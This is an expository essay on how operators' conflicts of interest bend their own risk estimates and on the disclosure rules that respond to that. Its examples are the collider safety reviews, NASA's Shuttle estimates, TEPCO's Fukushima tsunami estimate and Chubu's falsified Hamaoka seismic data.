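# Conflicts of interest in operators' own risk estimates, and the disclosure rules that address them

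## What a self-reported risk estimate is and how interest can bend it

A self-reported risk estimate is an operator's own statement of how likely its activity is to cause serious harm. The operator is the company or agency that runs the activity and depends on it for revenue or funding, such as a space agency, a nuclear utility, a bank, a mining company or, in recent years, a developer of advanced AI models. The estimate can be a number, a category such as "low", or a sentence of reassurance. Regulators and the public rely on these estimates because the operator usually knows the activity far better than anyone else, but the operator also has the most to lose from an unfavorable estimate.

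An operator can have more than one estimate of the same danger. The internal figure is the one its engineers and managers hold or use among themselves, and the public figure is the one given to regulators, investors or the public. Estimates of the same danger can differ widely. Inside NASA in the 1980s, estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

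A conflict of interest exists when the party making an estimate gains or loses depending on the result. It arises from the party's position, so even an honest person can have one. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, a legal study of dangerous government research, Johnson (2016) uses the economic concept of moral hazard to explain the problem. The operator gets the benefit of going ahead, while other people suffer most of the harm if things go wrong. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, he adds that catastrophes are rare, so the managers who risk one will probably never see it happen, and they may have moved on by the time it does. An operator can therefore reason sensibly on its own behalf and still accept a risk that isn't worth taking for everyone else.

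### How a chain of failures becomes a number

Many numerical estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment, a method that breaks an accident into a chain of failures and combines their probabilities into one figure. Take an invented chemical plant with a tank that explodes if it overheats. Three things have to go wrong:

1. The main cooling pump fails. This happens in 1 year out of 100.
2. The backup pump then fails to start. This happens 1 time in 50.
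3. The staff then fail to drain the tank in time. This happens 1 time in 20.

Multiplying gives 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 explosion in 100,000 years. Nobody has observed the plant for that long, so the figure depends on some pump records and a guess about the staff.

The calculation is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already failed. If both pumps run off the same power line and half of the main pump's failures are power cuts, the backup fails about half the time it is needed, and the overall risk rises to roughly 1 in 4,000, 25 times the original estimate. Small adjustments also compound, so an analyst who halves each of the three probabilities, which an expert could probably defend in each case, lowers the estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 800,000.

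NASA's risk estimate for the Cassini probe had a questionable component. Cassini carried 72.3 pounds of plutonium and flew close past the Earth in August 1999 on its way to Saturn. NASA put the chance of an accidental re-entry below one in a million. Johnson found that this figure included a 3 in 1 trillion chance of a software error sending the craft off course and a 7 in 10 billion chance of an error in navigational design. Weeks after the flyby, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because some of its software used English units where the rest used metric ones. That loss is very hard to reconcile with the estimate of 3 in 1 trillion, although one loss on a different mission doesn't establish a failure rate.

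New technologies may have no failure records. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the *Challenger* disaster with the risks of AI, argues that this is normal in risk management, where probabilities are often imprecise and contested, and come from experts' qualitative judgement because a decision has to be made anyway. That seems right, and it means that much of the final number is opinion, usually that of people who work for the operator.

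### Clean records and small probabilities

An operator that has had no accidents will naturally cite its record. The strength of this evidence depends on the record's length. If each trial has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate, which is about 3/*n*.

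Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it often. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that a trial with no detected harm does not show that a drug is harmless. A thousand clean trials support a claim that the risk is no worse than 3 in 1,000. An operator needs about 300,000 clean trials to support a claim of 1 in 100,000 from the record alone.

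Very few operators of large, dangerous machines have a record like that. In a 2012 fact sheet quoted by Johnson, NASA cited 17 launches of plutonium power units over three decades without a failure. With so few trials, the exact calculation is better than the shortcut, and gives an upper bound of about 16% on the chance of failure. Before Cassini flew, NASA had estimated the chance of a launch accident at between 1 in 476 and 1 in 1,100, depending on the phase of flight. Those estimates may well have been sound, but 17 successful launches were too few to distinguish them from a chance of 1 in 10.

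The rule also assumes that the trials are alike and that a failure would have been visible. A longer record doesn't help if the system has changed, or if the harm takes years to appear.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

So a very small probability has to rest on an argument, and arguments contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

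$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(X \mid \text{not } A)$$

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the report's reasoning is sound. The reader wants P(X), the overall chance of catastrophe. Suppose a report gives a figure of one in a billion, the chance that it is seriously flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The case where the report is sound then adds about one in a billion to P(X), and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

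Retraction rates give a rough check on whether one in a thousand is a fair guess for the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious flaws may be less common in physics than in medicine, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

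They try the formula on particle colliders, chiefly the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory. They also try it on an older American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which collides gold nuclei. Before it started up in 2000, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert ordinary matter on contact and eventually consume the Earth. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the question. Three physicists at CERN, which was planning a similar experiment, wrote a separate study.

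In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the Brookhaven panel (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues) described a chain much like the one with the pumps. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter, and a collision would have to be able to make a lump with a negative charge. The panel put no probability on any of these links. It argued from theory that each was unlikely, and added that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) used cosmic-ray collisions in open space and the observed rate of exploding stars to put an upper bound on the risk of about 2 in a billion per year of operation.

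Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the second study's argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. For the formula's second term to be no larger than the published bound of 2 in a billion, the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument would then have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million. If it were 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 3 in a million, or 1,500 times the bound. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the right value. None of this makes the collider dangerous, but it does mean that the published bound was not a good summary of what was known.

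Jaffe and colleagues themselves pointed out that the CERN bound disappears if strangelets decay after a small fraction of a second, because one made in space would decay before reaching a star, while one made on Long Island could still do harm. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed another flaw that the experts had missed. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, since nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Correcting this mistake did not reveal a large risk, as the new bound was under 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the old one.

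The physicists' best reply is that the case for safety never depended on one calculation. The theoretical arguments are separate from the cosmic-ray bounds, and even Kent, who lists possible flaws in those bounds in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, says the flaws do not affect the theory. The reply is a good one, and the formula allows for it, because an independent second argument reduces the chance that everything fails at once. But a second argument cannot justify the most extreme estimates, because no chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support them. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), for example, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

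The correction matters much less when the estimate is already large. Adding a small error term to a 10% risk leaves it at about 10%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* observes that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are very far from tiny. The problem with those estimates therefore lies more in the judgements behind them.

### How interest gets in without a lie

Every estimate described so far involved choices, and an interested party can make each choice in good faith and still get the estimate it hoped for.

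One choice an operator makes is the scope of the estimate. Brookhaven's review assumed gold collisions over a ten-year programme. Johnson reports that by 2016 the collider was in its fifteenth year, had also run with copper and uranium, and had been upgraded to produce many times more collisions than the original design. The laboratory had commissioned no new safety assessment.

The choice of model can also let interest bend an estimate. Ord and colleagues warn that when several models exist and all are known to be incomplete, a person who wants a particular answer tends to arrive at it. The choice of data leaves similar room. Gold nuclei are too rare in cosmic rays for the Moon to provide a useful record of gold striking gold, so the Brookhaven panel used iron, on the ground that it was nearly as good for the purpose. That may be true, but a gold nucleus is more than three times as heavy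 as an iron nucleus, and the panel had to judge that the difference didn't matter.

The panel's clearest mistake was its threshold for acceptable risk. The first version of its review calculated an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth, and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". The true risk could have been zero, but US regulators often step in at a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the panel's bounds by the world's population and found that even the revised bound, ten times lower, allowed for up to 60,000 expected deaths. After his criticism, the panel dropped the word "comfortable" and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to approve the revised case, and in April 2003 its website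 still directed readers to the original.

Who signs a risk estimate also matters. The head of the laboratory chose the panel, and Judge Richard Posner, whose criticism Johnson recounts, noted that every member either planned to work on the collider or wanted its results for his own theories. One member had called the safety question "absurd" in an interview before the review was finished. The members were also among the people best qualified to answer that question, which is a common difficulty in choosing reviewers. Experiments on paid auditors have since measured how much this kind of dependence can change their conclusions.

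Sometimes the people running a risky project don't ask others whether it should go ahead. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton approved building the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago, knowing that a runaway reaction there would be a disaster. He didn't tell the university's president because, he later explained, the president could only have said no, "and this answer would have been wrong."

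Interest can also push a risk estimate up. Ord and colleagues expect the protestor's modelling to drift towards danger for the same reason that the advocate's drifts towards safety. Alarm brings campaigners attention and can bring researchers grants, and a company may like its product to sound powerful. NASA's figures implied about 5,000 deaths from a Cassini re-entry, while outside scientists offered 200,000, 1 million and 40 million. The spread alone doesn't show which estimates were biased, or in which direction. The CERN physicists, who found no danger, had interests on both sides. A delay at Brookhaven might have helped their own laboratory, but a finding of danger would also have threatened its planned experiment. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check an estimate, but it doesn't show how far off the estimate is.

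### Four kinds of rule

Lawmakers can require the operator to publish its estimate or give it to a regulator, have someone else check it, or punish false statements.

The mildest disclosure rule is a requirement to publish the estimate. US law already requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before any major project that may significantly affect the environment, and NASA wrote one for Cassini. It expressed the estimated 5,000 deaths as "an additional 0.0005 percent" above normal cancer fatalities, so readers had to calculate the number themselves. When opponents sued, the court checked that NASA had considered the risks and held that it could not "second guess" the agency's expertise.

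A regulator with authority over an operator can demand details that the public never sees, but an operator may have no such regulator. The US Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven, largely regulates its own research. In 1999 a task force of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees commercial reactors, concluded that outside regulation would remove an "inherent conflict of interest". The reform stalled, and Johnson found the department still regulating itself in 2016.

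Proposals for checking risk estimates differ mainly in who does the checking. According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), Posner suggested a federal board that would review research in fields such as high-energy physics and forbid projects that pose an undue risk to human survival. Johnson would give the job to the courts. Ord and colleagues favour a "blue" team that tries to estimate the risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to demonstrate a danger, with each criticising the other over several rounds. Kent wants experts with no stake in the experiment, and wants everyone to agree on an acceptable limit before the estimates come in. Agreeing on a limit first would take little effort and would have avoided the dispute at Brookhaven over what level of risk was comfortable.

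Penalties for false statements cover the fewest cases. They do not apply when an operator sincerely believes its estimate, even if it chose a convenient model or left a question unasked and the estimate proves badly wrong. They matter most when an operator's internal and public figures differ, because publishing one number while believing another is a false statement, and the operator's own files may show it.

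## The Space Shuttle: 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

In a well-known case, NASA's own people disagreed about the risk of the Space Shuttle, a reusable spacecraft that first flew in April 1981. On January 28, 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had burned through the O-rings, the rubber seals in a joint of one of the two solid-fuel boosters.

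*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, gives estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at around 1 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that management's figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

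### Where the figures came from

The simplest estimate came from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, whose job was to protect people on the ground during launches. He counted past flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 out of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Some of those were new designs on their first few flights, so Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for a mature rocket. Very careful inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. The Shuttle had two boosters, so if each failed once in 100 flights, NASA would lose a Shuttle about every 50 flights.

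Outside analysts had studied the same record before 1986 for a safety review, which a presidential directive required because NASA planned to use a Shuttle to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered Jupiter probe. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes their work. In a study published between 1979 and 1982, the J. H. Wiggins Company found that earlier solid rockets had failed between 1 time in 34 and 1 time in 59. The committee overseeing the contract thought this too pessimistic, since some of the motors were 10 to 20 years old. It "decided to assume" a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each Shuttle booster, and added an alternative of 1 in 10,000, reasoning that the makers had improved the motors to carry people. In 1983, two analysts at Teledyne Energy Systems reanalyzed the data for the Air Force. They complained that Wiggins had presented the launch record and then disregarded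 it, "apparently per sponsor direction", and they estimated the boosters' failure rate at around 1 in 100.

NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston published its own analysis in 1985. Analysts went through worksheets listing the ways parts could fail and assigned each one a probability level. They gave a level meaning 1 in 100,000 to a fracture in a booster's case or joints, which is very close to the failure that destroyed *Challenger* a year later.

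That figure covers one kind of failure, and a whole vehicle is riskier than any one of its parts. If a Shuttle had a hundred independent ways to fail catastrophically, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing it would be about 1 in 1,000. Yet managers used 1 in 100,000 for the whole vehicle too. Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a House committee that 1 in 1,000 was "probably a little pessimistic". He said the real risk "would be 10 to the minus 5, and that is our design objective."

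Feynman noticed the same confusion between an objective and an estimate in the 1985 analysis, which argued that the Shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. He asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Estimates for the Shuttle's three main engines varied in much the same way. NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, while the managers they reported to claimed 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA said 1 or 2 in 100.

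Feynman made his own estimate. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one unexpected problem. Each engine ran for 500 seconds per mission, so he put the risk at 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting problems that NASA already knew about. The people with the most to lose gave the lowest estimates of risk, as one would expect if their interests had biased them, but four estimates are too few to prove it.

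### What 25 flights could show

Over the 25 flights up to and including *Challenger*, the chance of at least one loss comes to

$$1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 22\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.99999^{25} \approx 0.025\%$$

for the engineers' and the managers' figures respectively. A loss was therefore almost 900 times likelier if the engineers were right. Suppose someone had been 99% sure of the managers' figure and had thought the engineers' figure the only alternative. After the accident, that person should have been about 90% sure of the engineers' figure. Comparing past forecasts of risk with what then happened is called backtesting, and a single accident is usually enough to discredit a very low forecast.

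The flight record is much less useful for choosing between high risk estimates, since one loss in 25 flights fits both 1 in 100 and 1 in 25 reasonably well. Before the accident, the record of 24 flights without a loss ruled out only a risk above about 1 in 8, by the rule of three.

### Money or sincere belief

Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to secure funding. Or they may have believed the figure, which would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers.

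A good deal of circumstantial evidence supports the first explanation. Haggai Cohen, a former deputy chief engineer, told IEEE Spectrum that during the Apollo programme NASA had paid General Electric to estimate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home. The estimate was below 5%. NASA's Administrator thought the numbers "could do irreparable harm" if they came out, and ended the study. In the early 1970s President Nixon, Congress and the White House budget office all had doubts about the Shuttle, so NASA had to present it as cheap and routine. When the Shuttle began flying, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

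But managers also had honest reasons for distrusting numerical risk estimates. Six of the seven Apollo landing attempts succeeded, which made General Electric's estimate look far too pessimistic. Will Willoughby, Apollo's head of reliability and safety, believed that careful design made a spacecraft safe and that statistics "have no place in engineering anywhere."

Officials also made bad arguments to one another in private. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings on earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, which would mean the design had failed. NASA also put a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, aboard *Challenger*, which suggests that officials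 did not privately expect to lose one flight in 100.

Ignorance alone probably doesn't explain the managers' estimate, since the Marshall engineers reported to the managers who contradicted them. Ignorance and the need for money probably both contributed. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director of launch vehicles, said that when the programme's survival was in doubt "some NASA people began to confuse desire with reality". Managers had a financial reason to believe the risk was low, and because NASA had chosen not to collect failure data, they had little reason to doubt it. Feynman gave no example of a manager who said 1 in 100 in private and 1 in 100,000 in public, so a law against knowingly false statements might well have caught nobody.

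NASA had a budget and a launch schedule to defend rather than sales. Its most important audience was therefore Congress, which funded the programme, so a frank risk estimate would have gone to the people who could cancel it. The launch schedule put pressure on safety standards before every flight.

The turbine blades in the engines' fuel pumps are an example. NASA originally required two samples to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. After inspectors found cracks, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which the earliest cracks had appeared. Feynman noted that *Challenger* was due to fly with an engine very close to that limit. Aviation regulators count a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Changes like these improve the record that a later analyst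 will use, so even an honest analyst can underestimate the risk.

### The figure after *Challenger*

In 1988 a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 78, give or take a factor of two. The official estimate had risen more than a thousandfold. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) charts later, lower estimates of 1 in 131 from a limited assessment (dated 1985, apparently a slip for 1995) and 1 in 234 from another in 1998.

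The real danger was probably rising at that point. NASA had stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the Shuttle's fuel tank, and more of it began to break off and hit the spacecraft. Benjamin and colleagues report that this raised the total risk by about 80%, starting with a December 1998 flight. In 2003, a piece of foam made a hole in the wing of the Shuttle *Columbia* during launch, causing it to break up on its way back to Earth on February 1 and killing its crew of seven. By 2005 NASA's rough estimate was back to about 1 in 100, and a spokesman told The New York Times (2005) that it had risen "because we have a better understanding" of the craft.

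As the programme ended, NASA used its latest model to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell significantly only after events such as the two accidents had exposed its main causes. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) quotes Hamlin's figures as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 near the end. An earlier version put the risk at 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16, according to *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), which relayed the figures from the newspaper *Florida Today*.

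If 1 in 10 is right, the engineers' figure was ten times too low and the managers' was 10,000 times too low. These retrospective estimates also came from NASA, and they may be somewhat high, because at a constant risk of 1 in 10 the chance of 24 flights without a loss is only 8%.

The Shuttle's programme manager, John Shannon, told *Florida Today* that "there was no way to know at the time." He was partly right. Benjamin and colleagues, one of whom worked at NASA headquarters, repeated the calculation without using what was learned from the two accidents. They found that the real risk just before *Challenger* was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown. Such an assessment would have given roughly 1 in 50, close to the estimate from Ullian's count of old rockets. Management's figure of 1 in 100,000 was about 2,000 times lower than that, a gap that missing knowledge does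 not explain.

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk were a constant 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would be 39%, compared with about one in a million if it were 1 in 100,000.

### What changed at NASA, and what didn't

Before 1986 NASA estimated the overall risk numerically mainly because the plutonium rules required it. Afterwards it set up a risk management programme to assess risk separately from normal engineering work. It hired contractors, and later its own safety engineers in Houston maintained a full probabilistic risk assessment, which they revised as they learned more and described in published papers. Readers could now see the figure and some of how NASA had reached it, but NASA still chose and paid the analysts.

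The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how little the safety staff's position had changed. The *Challenger* commission had asked for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office without giving its head that authority, and safety staff at its field centres still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. Congress's auditors objected to this arrangement in 1990, and the board found it still in place 13 years later. Programmes "bought" as much safety work as they could afford, and one division chief in Houston was expected to assess his own activities independently.

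The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that nobody in the Shuttle programme's management was responsible for assessing the overall risk. Since 2001 the programme had not required its contractor Boeing to analyse hazards to the Shuttle as a whole. NASA listed 4,222 hazards in its most serious category, had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. Many of the hazard reports that managers used to justify flights rested on words like "believed" or on the safe return of earlier flights. So NASA could publish a figure such as 1 in 234 while the people approving launches relied on much weaker reasoning. During *Columbia*'s last flight, the manager leading the mission team looked up the argument for flying after an earlier foam strike and called it "lousy" in an email.

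The board preferred the Air Force's arrangement, in which a separate non-profit organisation, the Aerospace Corporation, verifies that a rocket is ready. Launches under this system failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The rockets and budgets may also have differed, so independent checking may not account for the whole difference.

Feynman praised NASA's Shuttle software team because a separate group tested every program as a suspicious customer would. Even so, according to Orr, the software contained more than 300 undiscovered errors when *Challenger* flew.

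Before the Shuttle returned to space in July 2005, some of the outside reviewers checking NASA's repairs wrote a dissent, which SpaceRef published. They said NASA's leaders had concentrated on the board's 15 conditions for flying again and missed chances to deal with the organisational problems behind them.

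## Nuclear plants: tsunami and earthquake estimates, and a regulator with its own models

Unlike NASA, a nuclear utility answers to a safety regulator that can stop its plant from running, so a high risk estimate can cost the company years of revenue. In Japan, one utility took almost three years to give its regulator an alarming tsunami estimate it had calculated. Another chose its earthquake data to get the figure it wanted. The US regulator has built its own risk models of the plants it oversees, which partly addresses this conflict of interest.

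### Fukushima Daiichi and the 15.7-metre wave

When Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) got permission to build the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1966, it planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the highest recorded at a nearby port. In 2002 it recalculated, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and raised the figure to 5.7 metres. The ground around most of the reactors was about 10 metres above sea level.

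In July 2002 a government earthquake panel warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, an undersea fault zone off the Pacific coast, including the stretch off Fukushima, which had no record of one. TEPCO tested this in 2008 by modelling the earthquake that caused a disastrous tsunami farther north in 1896 as if it had struck off Fukushima. According to Japan Press Weekly (2011), a Communist Party publication, the model showed that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake there would produce waves of 8.4 to 15.7 metres. The highest would have flooded the reactor buildings.

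Staff presented the result to management in June 2008. According to the government's Investigation Committee, Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, heard that a seawall might cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. In July he decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, and to leave the plant as it was in the meantime.

TEPCO told the regulator very little about its tsunami estimates. *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11* reports that the company mentioned to an official in September 2009 that a tsunami could exceed 6 metres, and that the official asked for no precautions. TEPCO handed over the 2008 results in writing on March 7, 2011, 33 months after its managers had seen them. *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012) describes a meeting that day at which officials and the company discussed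 the worst case.

Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent water 11.5 to 15.5 metres high around the reactor buildings. The water destroyed the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The accident displaced more than 160,000 people at the peak.

### Was the estimate too uncertain to act on?

TEPCO defended itself in 2011 by calling the calculation a trial. Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* quotes a spokesman who said the company had assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". No such tsunami had originated off the Fukushima coast before, so TEPCO had nothing to base a model on and used an earthquake from elsewhere. The government panel had also rated its own forecast for the trench low in reliability.

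The 2008 estimate of 15.7 metres assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake. The actual earthquake was magnitude 9.0, which releases about 11 times as much energy, and it broke a far larger area of the fault. The close match between the estimate and the real wave was therefore partly luck, and it makes the estimate look better founded than it was.

All this is a fair reason for not treating 15.7 metres as a firm prediction, but a much weaker one for keeping 5.7 metres, which assumed that an earthquake missing from a few centuries of records would not happen. TEPCO also had cheaper options than a seawall, such as watertight doors or a spare generator on higher ground. Farther down the coast, the owner of the Tokai No. 2 plant had raised a wall after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007. The work was unfinished in 2011, but it kept enough pumps dry to cool the reactor.

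In its internal inquiry of June 2012, TEPCO still maintained that nobody could have foreseen the tsunami, but that October a reform task force inside the company conceded that TEPCO could have prepared better. The task force said TEPCO had feared that new measures against severe accidents would alarm people living nearby, help opponents who were suing it, and perhaps force it to shut reactors until the work was done. The task force was describing accident measures in general rather than the 2008 decision, but the same fears would have applied to a public admission that the plant might flood.

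NAIIC, the independent commission set up by Japan's parliament, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" in July 2012. It blamed the regulator as well as the company. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the commission concluded that the industry had in effect captured the agency. So earlier disclosure might not have been enough. The official who heard in 2009 about waves above 6 metres, higher than the plant's figure of 5.7 metres, did nothing with the information.

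Japanese courts have mostly accepted the argument from uncertainty:

- **Criminal case.** The Tokyo District Court acquitted three former executives of negligence in 2019. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two who were still alive in March 2025.
- **Shareholders' case.** In 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay ¥13 trillion. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order on June 6, 2025, holding that they could not reasonably have predicted such a tsunami, as *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports.
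- **Evacuees' cases against the state.** The Supreme Court cleared the government in June 2022. TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees* describes a later ruling with similar reasoning, in which the judge found that a seawall designed from the estimates of the time would not have stopped the flood. On September 2, 2026, the Osaka District Court also rejected a claim against the state by 221 evacuees, according to 张 (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, and ordered TEPCO to pay some of them about ¥90 million in total.

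The awards against TEPCO are weak evidence of what it knew, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for an accident whether or not it was at fault. The executives' cases depended on whether they had a duty to prevent the accident, which is hard to establish from a disputed forecast. A duty to report the forecast could have a much lower threshold. US rules, for instance, require a nuclear operator to notify the regulator within two working days of identifying information with significant implications for public safety. The operator still judges what is significant, and TEPCO would probably have said that a trial calculation was not significant.

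### Hamaoka: choosing the earthquake

After the accident, Japan replaced its regulator with a more independent one, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), and wrote stricter rules. In 2014 and 2015, Chubu Electric Power asked the NRA to approve the restart of two reactors at Hamaoka, the company's only nuclear plant. The plant lies in the zone where geologists expect a great earthquake from the Nankai Trough.

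Chubu had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience. It simulated how each possible earthquake would shake the site, and because the details of a rupture are random, each simulation gave a different wave. Chubu told the NRA that it generated 20 waves for each case and used the one closest to their average as the representative wave.

The company cheated in two ways. Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended* explains that before 2018 the company made many sets of 20 waves and submitted the set it preferred. Later it first chose the wave it wanted, then picked 19 others that made this wave look like the average. The magazine reports that a contractor searched through more than 1,000 candidates, and in some cases nearly 30,000.

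A search that large can turn up waves much weaker than the average. Suppose the strength of the simulated waves follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the average. The weakest of 20 waves would typically be about 19% below average, the weakest of 1,000 about 32%, and the weakest of 30,000 about 41%. Chubu didn't necessarily take the weakest, since it also wanted results that looked plausible. But the head of its nuclear department said there had probably been an intention "to make the seismic motion appear smaller".

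The second method is particularly difficult to detect. A reviewer who recalculated the average of the 20 submitted waves would have found that the representative wave was the closest to it. To detect the method, the reviewer would have needed the thousands of waves that Chubu had discarded.

Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, written for an anti-nuclear group, links the second method to a demand from the regulator. In May 2018 the NRA told Chubu to make the more severe assumption that earthquakes on a fault just west of the plant could begin 5 kilometres down instead of 8. Chubu's final figures for that fault reached 1,115 gal horizontally and 535 vertically (980 gal is the acceleration due to gravity). Both were just under Chubu's existing general standard for those reactors, which was 1,200 horizontally and 600 vertically.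 Kamisawa suggests, as a guess, that the company wanted to avoid exceeding that standard by much, which would explain why a tougher assumption in one part of the calculation led to more manipulation in another.

The NRA approved the 1,200-gal figure in September 2023. It learned of the problem in February 2025, when a whistleblower outside the agency contacted it through an official protection scheme (The Japan News, *Japan's Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal*, 2026). Chubu admitted the misconduct to the agency that December and told the public on January 5, 2026. Two days later, the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called it "fabrication of critical inspection data", and the agency halted its review (Free Malaysia Today, *Japan stops Chubu Electric's nuclear review due to flawed seismic data*, 2026).

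A committee of outside lawyers reported in September that at least 208 of the 225 suspect assessments involved improper practices, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Too few documents survived to judge the other 17. The committee found that the falsification had begun by 2012 and that staff had felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that people inside the company raised concerns in 2019 and 2021 and that senior managers dismissed them. The committee directly connected the company's financial interest to its optimistic estimates, a connection that was hard to make at NASA.

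Chubu withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that in November the company announced penalties for seven former executives, including a request that one retired president return half of six months' pay. By December 1 the regulator's staff had placed the case in the most serious of four categories, and an official penalty was expected before the end of the year, according to Japanese media cited in 张's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为"最严重"级别* (2026).

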